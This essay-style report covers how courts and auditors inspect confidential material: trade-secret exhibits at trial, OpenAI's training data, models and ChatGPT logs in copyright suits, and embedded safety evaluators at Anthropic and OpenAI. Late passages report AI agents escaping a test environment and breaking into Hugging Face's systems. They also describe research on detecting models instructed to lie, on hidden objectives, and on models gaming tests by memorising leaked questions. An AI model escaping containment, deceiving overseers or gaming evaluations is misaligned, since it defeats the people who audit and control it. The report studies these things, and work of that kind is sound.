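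The weak point comes after the trial, when discharged jurors are ordinarily free to talk about it. Some want to, as did the dozen who stayed behind after Bookout v. Toyota. In a trade-secret case, the judge needs to tell jurors that this freedom does not extend to the secrets. Section 1835 seems broad enough to support an order to that effect, since it directs courts to take whatever action is necessary and appropriate to preserve confidentiality. A signature would record that each juror had understood the duty, but the duty itself would come from the judge.

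Courts can be less strict with jurors than with experts because jurors pose a smaller risk. A juror sees a few drawings or figures for several minutes, has no copy to take home, and probably couldn't use them commercially. An expert in the review room may spend weeks with an entire program and then return to work in the same industry. Jurors would pose a greater risk if the secret were short and easy to remember, such as a contract price or the fact that a company had considered and abandoned a particular design.

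### When someone shows the secret openly

Neglecting these precautions can be expensive, though perhaps less so than lawyers sometimes warn. The most recent warning comes from a Texas case. WorldVue, which supplies television and internet services to hotels, sued its competitor Enseo in January 2026, accusing Enseo and two former WorldVue sales leaders of taking customer lists and contract data. WorldVue quickly obtained a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant before hearing the other side.

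At a hearing on 17 February, WorldVue's lawyers introduced a spreadsheet as evidence without asking the judge to seal it or close the courtroom. They then realised the problem and withdrew it. According to Murray, the spreadsheet contained the trade secrets WorldVue claimed, so withdrawing it left no evidence of them in the record. The judge dissolved the restraining order and entered judgment against WorldVue. Murray thinks a request to seal would probably have avoided this.

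Enseo's lawyer, Travis DeArman, gave Speight (2026) a different account in *How We Won*. Speight writes that the spreadsheet held Enseo's confidential information, not WorldVue's, and that the judge dismissed only part of the case. Both descriptions could be partly right, because Enseo's files might have included a list it had allegedly taken from WorldVue. DeArman said the mistake had helped his side but was not the main reason it won. WorldVue had not shown that it faced future harm that money could not repair, and it had asked for an injunction so broad that its own executives could not explain what it covered.

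DeArman has reason to credit his own arguments rather than his opponent's blunder, but his explanation fits the legal test for an injunction, so it is too strong to say that WorldVue lost its claim because of one spreadsheet. The company appealed on the day of the judgment to the state appeals court in Dallas, which does not appear to have ruled yet.

Courts do not always treat a secret as lost once it is mentioned in open court. In *Gates Rubber v. Bando* (1993), a federal appeals court held that an owner had done enough to preserve the secrecy of information revealed at a hearing, because its lawyers had watched who was in the room and had the record sealed afterwards. Revealing a secret to a few lawyers differs greatly from revealing it to the press.

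A longer Texas dispute shows what a trade secret owner can lose and keep. HouseCanary, a property analytics company, was in litigation with Title Source, later renamed Amrock. Their protective order did not cover sealing at trial. Over seven weeks, lawyers questioned witnesses about 14 exhibits, displayed parts of them in the courtroom and read passages to the jury, according to Winston & Strawn's *Texas Appellate Court Holds That Trade Secret Exhibits Displayed Openly at Trial*. HouseCanary did not ask the judge to seal the exhibits until after the trial.

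The trial judge agreed, but the dispute over those exhibits lasted for years. In 2021 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that HouseCanary had to satisfy the state's ordinary procedure for sealing court records, even though Texas trade-secret law favours secrecy. It also declined to hold that HouseCanary had automatically given up its trade secrets by using the documents in open court, Locke Lord (2021) reported. HouseCanary eventually lost in March 2023, when an appeals court in San Antonio refused to seal any of the 14 exhibits, according to Jackson Walker, the law firm that represented the media organisations that opposed sealing.

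HouseCanary could no longer keep competitors from reading the 14 exhibits, but it still won money. After an appeals court threw out its original $706 million award, a second jury gave it $175 million in March 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026). A company can claim compensation for a secret that was still secret when a rival took it, even if the public learns it later.

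## Inspection of training data and models in the OpenAI copyright cases

Courts designed review rooms for program code, which a trained person can read, but much of the important evidence about an AI system is not code. Authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for copying their work to train its models and for reproducing it in answers to users. To prove this, they want to search the training data (the text from which a model learns), test the models, and read what ChatGPT has told its users. Since 2024, lawyers and judges have extended the rules for code rooms to cover the data and the models, and judges have ordered OpenAI to hand over more than 100 million conversations.

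### The authors' room in San Francisco

In September 2024 a group of authors that included Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Paul Tremblay agreed with OpenAI on how their lawyers and experts would inspect its training data. The writers alleged that the company had downloaded hundreds of thousands of books from "shadow libraries", websites that share books without permission. They pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their novels and analyse the themes in depth. Futurism described the agreement as the first under which OpenAI let outsiders view its training data.

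The terms for inspecting OpenAI's training data came almost entirely from source-code review rooms. OpenAI would put the data on a secured computer, without internet or network access, at its San Francisco office. Visitors had to show identification, sign a log and a non-disclosure agreement, and leave phones, computers and cameras outside. According to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024), which quotes the filing, they could take notes by hand or on a computer that OpenAI provided, but could not copy any training data into the notes. TechStory reported that visitors would move their typed notes to another device at the end of each day while OpenAI's representatives watched.

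The ban on copying is harder to justify for training data than for code, because a company writes its own code, while the authors were looking for text they had written. A competitor could learn from OpenAI's choice of sources and the way it filtered them. But a reviewer could copy one matching paragraph of a novel without revealing much about either, and the authors needed such paragraphs as evidence.

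The authors suing OpenAI later won broader access. On 27 January 2025, a federal judge in California ordered the company to give their lawyers a complete dataset it had used to train GPT-4, according to *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise. AI companies had argued that such discovery would reveal trade secrets and cover far more than the works in dispute. Debevoise treated the order as the first answer to that argument.

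### The news publishers' sandbox

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and several other news publishers followed. District Judge Sidney Stein and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang are handling their cases in New York, together with suits by authors.

At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no efficient tools for searching its training data, and that a search would take either side a very long time. It offered a "sandbox" instead, a single room in San Francisco where the publishers' lawyers and experts could search the data on laptops OpenAI supplied. The court asked why it would be more practical for the publishers to search, but it accepted OpenAI's account and ordered the sandbox. This history comes from a motion for sanctions that the publishers filed much later (News Plaintiffs, 2026), so the selection of facts favours them.

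The publishers worked on virtual machines, which are computers simulated by software on a larger system. OpenAI's engineers could change these machines during the inspection. In the first week the publishers counted nearly a dozen disruptions. They complained that OpenAI had refused to install some software they had sent in advance and had shut down searches they had started. By mid-November their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching.

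OpenAI's engineers then accidentally erased work on one of the machines. On 20 November the publishers told the court that they had lost all their programs and search results on it. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says instead that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using to store its searches. OpenAI says that no actual data was lost and that the Times only had to run its searches again.

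In both accounts, a change to the machine destroyed at least part of the publishers' work. Searches are easy to rerun if the programs survive, but the publishers said those were lost too. Without its folder, a search result may also no longer show which dataset it came from. Delaware's default standard keeps the producing party away from the review computer during discovery, so OpenAI's engineers would have had no opportunity to make this mistake under it.

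After the erasure, the publishers argued again that OpenAI should search its own data. The two sides negotiated for three more months over what OpenAI would look for. By the publishers' count, they received the results nine months after OpenAI had told the court that it could not do such searches. Reviewers normally run their own searches so that the data's owner does not learn their legal theory or control the results. The publishers revealed little by naming their own articles, but they had to trust OpenAI's search.

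The News Plaintiffs came to doubt what OpenAI had told the court about its tools. In April 2026 they questioned an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, under oath for a second time. According to the News Plaintiffs, his testimony showed that an internal effort called Project Giraffe had already built tools for searching both the training data and users' conversations. OpenAI had previously told the court that Giraffe addressed a different, though closely related, question. Most of Monaco's testimony is blacked out in the public copy of the motion, so outsiders cannot judge whether it supports the accusation. If it does, the court made the publishers work in a locked room for months because it believed OpenAI's description of its own tools.

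### Questioning a model instead of reading it

An expert can find the line of source code that performs a particular task, but she can't find a newspaper article by reading a model's weights, because if the model has memorised it, that memory is spread over a great many numbers. She instead tests for memorisation by querying the model. She might type the first two sentences of an article, ask the model to continue, and compare its answer with the rest of the original. A long word-for-word match is strong evidence of memorisation, because the model is very unlikely to produce the same 200 words by chance. A failure to match is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorised the article, since its answers vary and a different prompt, or a tenth attempt, might succeed.

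Querying a model uses computing power, and OpenAI and the New York Times disagreed over who should pay for it. In November 2024, OpenAI proposed to let the Times's expert query its models in an isolated environment, with the first $15,000 of queries free and the rest at half the retail price. According to HackSignal's *OpenAI's $15,000 Model Inspection Cap Sparks Legal Battle with New York Times*, the newspaper estimated that it needed about $800,000 worth of queries at retail prices. If the $15,000 was also measured at retail prices, the free allowance would have covered less than 2 percent of the testing, and the Times would have paid about $390,000 for the rest. It is unclear how the court resolved the dispute.

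OpenAI had a legitimate interest in some limit, since an opponent with unlimited free queries has no reason to use them sparingly. But a low cap could easily make the expert miss a rarely reproduced passage, which may turn up only after many attempts. Retail prices also normally include a profit margin. Charging the Times only for the computing power it used would have discouraged waste without letting OpenAI profit from its opponent's investigation. Best of AI's *OpenAI accused of trying to profit off AI model inspection in court* (2024) noted that the outcome could affect later cases where members of the public want to inspect a model for alleged harms, and few of them could spend as much as the Times.

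The expert also chooses the prompts, which makes her results easy to attack. In an objection to a later court order, OpenAI (2025) complained that one publisher's evidence included threats to murder a kitten and trigger a thermonuclear war unless the model completed news articles word for word. It also cited the publishers' admission that the examples in a Times exhibit did not reflect "how your average user is using ChatGPT". Strange prompts can still show that a model has stored an article, because a threat does not give the model text it hasn't already learned, but they don't measure how often ordinary readers get articles this way.

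Jurors would also want to know how many attempts failed. In Disney v. Midjourney, Hollywood studios are suing an image-generation company over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (Tushnet, 2026) reports that the studios agreed to identify the prompts behind the images in their complaints, but Midjourney could not force them to reveal prompts whose results they had not used. Music publishers took a similar position in their suit against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, over song lyrics. Midpage's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic* reports that the publishers produced nearly 5,000 pairs of prompts and answers they had relied on but claimed legal privilege for the unused ones.

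Keeping these prompts private protects the lawyers' thinking, but jurors could then see ten striking copies without learning whether it took ten attempts or ten thousand to produce them. The company that runs the model may be able to find the number in its own records. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI searched its logs for the Times's examples shortly after the Times sued.

### The fight over users' conversations

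Only records of real conversations can show how often ChatGPT gives news articles to ordinary users. Unlike source code, these records contain private information about people outside the lawsuit. In its objection, OpenAI mentioned users who had asked for help with household budgets, wedding vows and a relative's illness.

The publishers first had to stop OpenAI from deleting ChatGPT conversation logs. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, recalled that in January 2025 she had refused to order "wholesale preservation" of the logs. On 13 May she ordered OpenAI to keep all the logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had chosen to erase. OpenAI replied that the publishers had no evidence that anyone used ChatGPT to read their articles and then deleted the conversation to hide it. Stein upheld the order in June, and thought it a "permissible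 inference" that some users would want to delete conversations because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). That October the two sides agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve the logs, in the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

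The parties next disputed how many conversations the publishers could see. The publishers asked for 120 million of the tens of billions OpenAI held, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The Decoder reported OpenAI's warning that the logs often ran to more than 5,000 words and might include addresses or passwords. The publishers accepted 20 million as a first step. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that matched.

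OpenAI had a strong argument about relevance. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the publishers and their expert expected only 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the 20 million sampled conversations, or 200 to 1,200, to contain relevant outputs. In another letter, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI argued that courts do not let people suing Google dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users.

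Wang nevertheless ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. The judges held that even conversations without news content could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. That defence depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original, so how people ordinarily use ChatGPT is relevant. Wang considered users' privacy adequately protected, and Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) gives her three reasons: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reported that she had rejected OpenAI's proposal to search the conversations itself.

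When OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, an AI tool had blacked out more than 19 billion items, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable" at a hearing in January. OpenAI produced a more readable version a week later, when only a week remained for gathering evidence. The News Plaintiffs say that this version still hid many of their own names and web addresses, and that OpenAI had replaced nearly a tenth of the conversations in the agreed sample, partly because it kept deleting logs after Wang told it to stop. Removing private details does protect users, as OpenAI says, but an owner that decides what counts as private can also remove evidence, even unintentionally.

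In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections of conversations, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that these dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to block copied books and articles, so they should show what its models produced without it. Wang also found that Monaco had not been properly prepared for his first round of questioning. She wrote that OpenAI's objections and his answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

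Two months later, OpenAI told the publishers that the larger collection had been on the virtual machine for inspecting training data since April 2025. OpenAI had spent months resisting producing a file that it had already made available there, and the publishers had not recognised it. Access to all the files on a machine is of limited use if the owner does not explain what they are.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations. They also asked the judge to tell the jury, as an established fact, that the logs contained substantial copying of their articles, or would have if OpenAI had produced them properly. Jurors would then receive a conclusion about the conversations instead of the evidence. OpenAI's public timeline, which runs to 30 October 2026, lists no ruling on the request, but OpenAI might have omitted an unfavorable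 one.

### A sample the other side can check

Midjourney's users also produce far more than anyone can review. The company stores each request and its results as a "job". In 2026 it agreed with the studios on a way of choosing jobs that the studios can check for themselves. As ACEDS's *Disney v. Midjourney* (2026) describes it, the procedure works like this for each character or group of characters:

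1. Midjourney searches its database for jobs that match agreed keywords.
2. It runs the identifier of every matching job through SHA-256, a public formula that turns it into a random-looking value.
3. It sorts these values and selects the 385 jobs with the lowest ones.
4. It gives the studios those jobs, along with a list of every matching job's identifier and value.

The values do not depend on what a picture shows, so Midjourney cannot use them to favour harmless pictures. The studios can repeat the calculation to confirm that they received the right 385 jobs. They also learn how many jobs matched, and if a job they know about is not on the list, they can prove that the search missed it. Midjourney's staff must certify in writing that they followed the procedure.

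The number 385 comes from a standard formula for sample size:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384.2

Here 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 percent confidence, 0.5 is the proportion that makes an estimate least certain, and 0.05 is the margin of error. If 70 percent of the sample shows Darth Vader, the true share among all matching jobs is probably between 65 and 75 percent, whether there are 50,000 or 50 million.

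ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, published this account by the lawyer Kelly Twigger, who contrasts the procedure with OpenAI's 20 million logs. That number was a compromise, and she is right that the publishers had no comparable way to check how OpenAI had picked the logs. But a sample of 385 would have been useless for ChatGPT's logs, because if 0.006 percent of conversations are relevant, a reader needs to go through nearly 17,000 on average to find one. Small samples can work for Midjourney because the studios could name the characters in advance and search for them. In the agreement, the studios also gave up the right to argue that the sample is unrepresentative.

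### Whether model weights count as source code

The lawyers in these cases have mostly borrowed their secrecy rules from software litigation, where there was no need to mention model weights. The Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), from the authors' suits against OpenAI, has a source-code tier that covers computer code, as well as formulas and technical documents that define or "describe in detail the algorithms or structure of software," but does not name weights. The order leaves training data to a separate protocol, which prevails if the two conflict.

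Weights do not clearly fit this definition. They determine what a model does, so an owner could argue that they define its algorithms. But no programmer wrote them, and a list of numbers does not describe anything in detail to a reader. A judge who excluded them from the definition would probably still put them in the AEO tier. That would be much worse for the owner, because experts can normally keep copies of AEO material in their own offices. Companies could avoid the argument by adding "model weights" to the definition.

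According to Anthropic's *Defendant's Reply in Support of Motion for Clarification of Protective Order* (2025), the protective order in Concord v. Anthropic follows the Northern District of California's model. Any source-code tier in it therefore probably has the same gap. The order in Disney v. Midjourney also has a source-code tier, but Vondran (2026) stresses in *Why Discovery Battles May Shape the Future of Generative AI* that the order only sets out procedures and does not require Midjourney to produce any code.

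A separate ruling in the Midjourney case mentions weights, but it concerns the studios' own AI. Tushnet reports that the studios must produce documents "sufficient to show" how they developed or trained consumer image or video generators on the works in dispute, "including training datasets, datasources, or model weights". A technical summary might satisfy much of that request, so the ruling is not an order to hand over a working model.

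In Getty Images' English suit against Stability AI, the weights were public, so an expert could study them in her own office. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Getty Images (US) Inc and others v Stability AI Limited*, part of Getty's claim was that Stability had made the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, available for download.

None of these orders or filings records a company giving an opponent direct access to secret weights. The plaintiffs have had little reason to fight for it, because a copyright case depends mainly on a model's training data and outputs. The weights would matter if a company accused a rival of stealing its model. Even then, the two companies could identify an exact copy by comparing checksums, without showing each other the files. If the rival had trained the stolen model further, the checksums would differ, and an expert would have to compare the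 weights themselves.

### Lawyers with several cases against one company

AI companies face many similar lawsuits, so a lawyer who sees their secrets in one case may want to use them in another. The secrets can include future products. In Concord v. Anthropic, Judge Van Keulen opened discovery to unreleased prototypes and versions of Claude still in development, if Anthropic had trained them on the publishers' lyrics (Van Keulen, 2024, *Judge Van Keulen defines "Claude" for discovery*).

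In December 2025 Anthropic accused the music publishers' lawyers of treating its confidential documents as a "reference library" for future cases. Anthropic said the lawyers believed they could consult the documents while preparing a new suit, as long as the complaint did not disclose or rely on them. The publishers answered that they had always obeyed the protective order. Anthropic could not identify a specific breach, and blamed this on the publishers' refusal to say how they were using the material.

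In the decisions that Anthropic cites, courts do not expect lawyers to achieve "total amnesia" about evidence they have seen, but they forbid them to search one case's documents for material to use in another. An honest lawyer can follow this rule. It is difficult to enforce, because a lawyer who remembers where the useful facts are can often find a public source for them and start there.

### Size, computing power and control of the machine

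Ford's throttle software had about a million lines of code, while a large model can have hundreds of billions of weights. The New York order limits a printout to 50 consecutive pages of code. At 500 numbers a page, 50 pages would hold 25,000 weights, or one four-millionth of a model with 100 billion. Limits on printing are therefore almost irrelevant to weights, because printed weights would be useless both to an expert inspecting the model and to someone trying to steal it.

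Electronic copying is far more dangerous than taking notes. In a common two-byte format, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a drive small enough to hide in a pocket. Anyone with that drive and enough processors could run the model, whereas a thief who took only the source code would still have to gather the data and pay for the training. Owners of valuable models therefore have good reason to insist on the strictest rules about devices, even where they relax the rules on notes.

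A large model also needs much more computing power than a review room usually has. The New York order requires a review computer comparable to those the owner's staff use to work with source code, and an ordinary workstation may be enough to meet that requirement. Running a large model takes a group of specialised processors with far more memory. An independent agent of the kind Delaware uses would have to rent this equipment and secure it well enough for the owner to trust it with the weights. Leaving the model in the owner's data centre is much cheaper.

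A model's owner has more control when an expert queries the model on the owner's servers than it has in a source-code review room. Once a code review begins, a court can forbid the owner to monitor the screen, as the Texas order for Facebook did. But the servers running a model receive every question and generate every answer, so the owner could learn from the questions what the expert suspects. Judges already take milder forms of this problem seriously. In a suit against Meta, the Northern District of California refused to limit the plaintiffs to five paper copies of source code, partly because asking Meta for more could involve it in their work with their experts.

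The owner could also run a different version of the model from the one in dispute, or put a filter in front of it, as OpenAI did for its public product. The expert might not notice, because a model that fails to reproduce an article looks much the same whether it never learned the text or a filter blocked it. A checksum would identify the weights, but she cannot calculate one for a file on someone else's server. A court could require the owner to state under oath which version and filters it is running. It could also appoint a neutral technician to visit the data centre, calculate the checksum and confirm that the servers have loaded that file.

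## Outside auditors' access to frontier AI models

Outside court, the closest existing equivalent to a source-code review is a safety audit, in which an AI company lets another organisation examine its models and test results. The auditors sign confidentiality agreements and report to people who cannot see most of the evidence, much as reviewers do in a lawsuit. But no judge orders the access, so the auditors see only what the company agrees to show them.

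An auditor with black-box access can only query a model and read its answers, which is what OpenAI offered the New York Times's expert. White-box access includes the model's internals, such as its weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while turning a question into an answer. Time and background information matter too. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that outside evaluators often get little of either, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

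Stephen Casper and colleagues made an influential case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), when auditors of leading models mostly just queried them. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which prompts are likely to defeat a safeguard instead of guessing, study how the model reaches an answer, or train it a little further to bring out abilities it does not normally show. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents, code, training data and the company's own test results.

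### What deeper access lets an auditor detect

The benefit of deeper access depends on what an auditor is looking for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to stand in for auditors on three auditing tasks. They varied each network's depth of access to the audited model, amount of data and size.

The first task was to measure how differently a model treats two groups. If its average prediction is 0.6 for one group and 0.5 for the other, the fairness gap is 0.1. Seeing the internals reduced the average error in estimating this gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. Making more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large. This makes sense, because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see.

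In the second task, auditors tried to catch a company that receives a question and reports the model's answer to a different one. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors by how often they rated a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, however many queries they made. Those who also saw the raw score behind each prediction and all the hidden layers averaged about 0.69. A company that runs the model on its own servers can therefore deceive a black-box auditor quite easily, but faking a consistent set of internal numbers is harder.

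In the third task, the auditors had to spot lies by four large language models instructed to deceive the user about simple true-or-false statements. The scores work the same way.

| What the auditor could see | 100 labelled transcripts | 3,000 labelled transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer, the closest to the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Activations from one layer plus 100 transcripts gave slightly better results than 3,000 transcripts alone. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, though Mistral, one of the four models, was an exception. If this holds more widely, a company could give auditors much of the benefit of white-box access by sharing one layer's activations but not the weights.

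However, the auditors were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they had not trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model under pressure changes its usual answer, the auditors could not detect the lies of two of the models, and they tended to do worse when they saw more of the internals. A real auditor would not know in advance how a model might deceive her, so the lower score is probably the better guide.

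The first two experiments used tiny models, and none of the three tested what an auditor could do by retraining a model or reading its training data. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with access to the weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model failed. That result supports Casper's argument, but it does not show how much the weights and the data each helped.

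### Secure rooms and clean teams

Companies resist white-box access mainly because they fear theft. To address this concern, Casper and colleagues proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards, including secure on-site facilities where auditors could work with a model without taking it away. These facilities would resemble source-code review rooms, with non-disclosure agreements in place of protective orders.

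In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also suggest sharing some information on site with only part of the audit team, under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. Lawyers would call the place a clean room and the group a clean team. When two competitors plan a merger, for example, a clean team with no part in setting prices may compare their confidential costs and tell managers whether the deal makes sense. If the merger collapses, neither company's managers have learned the other's figures. The idea is the same as Markey's test in *U.S. Steel*, except that a contract enforces it. Using a clean team also has the same drawback as the AEO tier, because the rest of the auditing organisation must stand behind conclusions it cannot fully check.

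Brundage and colleagues also propose having AI summarise information too sensitive to share directly. Something similar happened after OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

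*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four assurance levels for audits. The first describes the best practice of early 2026. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the paper's authors think the top two levels are not yet feasible. Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now audit AI companies, so they have both experience in the field and an interest in its growth.

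### METR's staff at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

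Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (the design of its layers and how they connect). Anthropic chose METR itself, and AI companies generally choose their own evaluators.

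Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other AI companies, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it. The six evaluators are in effect a clean team, since even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work.

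Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, whereas a court's tiers sort documents. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in the lowest, and Anthropic says it will consider promoting it after the review.

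Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an authority that can legally demand documents, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's consent.

A separate METR project shows how much redaction can remove. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the company's progress would give others "a roadmap" to go faster, according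 to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both points are reasonable, but readers have to trust METR's judgement.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
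| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A six-week pilot starting in early December |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training, in order to find and fix faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

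OpenAI chose the organisations and must approve the staff Transluce sends. It says it screens them for security and confidentiality problems and for conflicts of interest. Depending on the task, assessors may see model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They may also talk to the researchers responsible, although Mother Jones reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to.

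Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in unusual detail. Transluce's team will use a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

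*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo as saying that under its terms it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask assessors to delay publication.

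OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Critics include three safety researchers who had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and whom OpenAI had recently fired. According to thezvi, they believe the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. These researchers have a grievance against OpenAI, as does Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing the company. But Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, which largely settles whether the pilot provides the access Altman promised.

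### Who settles a dispute

In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to open its files, and the company must persuade the judge if it wants to exclude a particular expert. OpenAI can reject a Transluce employee without persuading anyone outside the company. A judge can also punish a company that delays or hides evidence, as the news publishers have asked the court to do in their case against OpenAI. If a company obstructs an auditor, the auditor can complain publicly or leave.

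Transluce has the most developed procedure for disputes. It first raises a disagreement about access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company, or it can go to the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so at least one body outside management can compare the public version with the original. However, the committee is still part of OpenAI's own structure, and a judge with the same connection to one side would have to step aside.

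*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of public companies. This body could take over some of a judge's role. It would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That would discipline weak auditors, but someone would still need the power to make an unwilling AI company cooperate. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

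Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the companies also discussed familiar legal precautions, such as having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time. Observation would need a limit like the one in court review rooms, because a company could otherwise see what its auditors suspected and prepare answers.

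METR, Apollo and Transluce can all publicly explain how redactions affected their conclusions. In this respect, they have better terms than Adams, who said that court orders kept him from describing flaws he had seen in STRmix.

### Keeping the auditor's tests secret

In a 2025 position paper, *Ensuring Mutual Privacy Is Necessary for Effective External Evaluation of Proprietary AI Systems*, Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne argue that an audit must protect both the company's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the company. They think current methods are particularly weak at protecting the evaluator.

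A test loses its value if the model has already seen the answers. Suppose a model can answer 40 percent of an auditor's questions. If half the questions leak into its training data and it memorises the answers, it will get all of those right and 40 percent of the rest, for a score of 70 percent. In a safety test, a model could learn to behave well on the auditor's scenarios without becoming any safer elsewhere. A company can cause this without intending to cheat, if it stores the auditor's queries and later trains on them.

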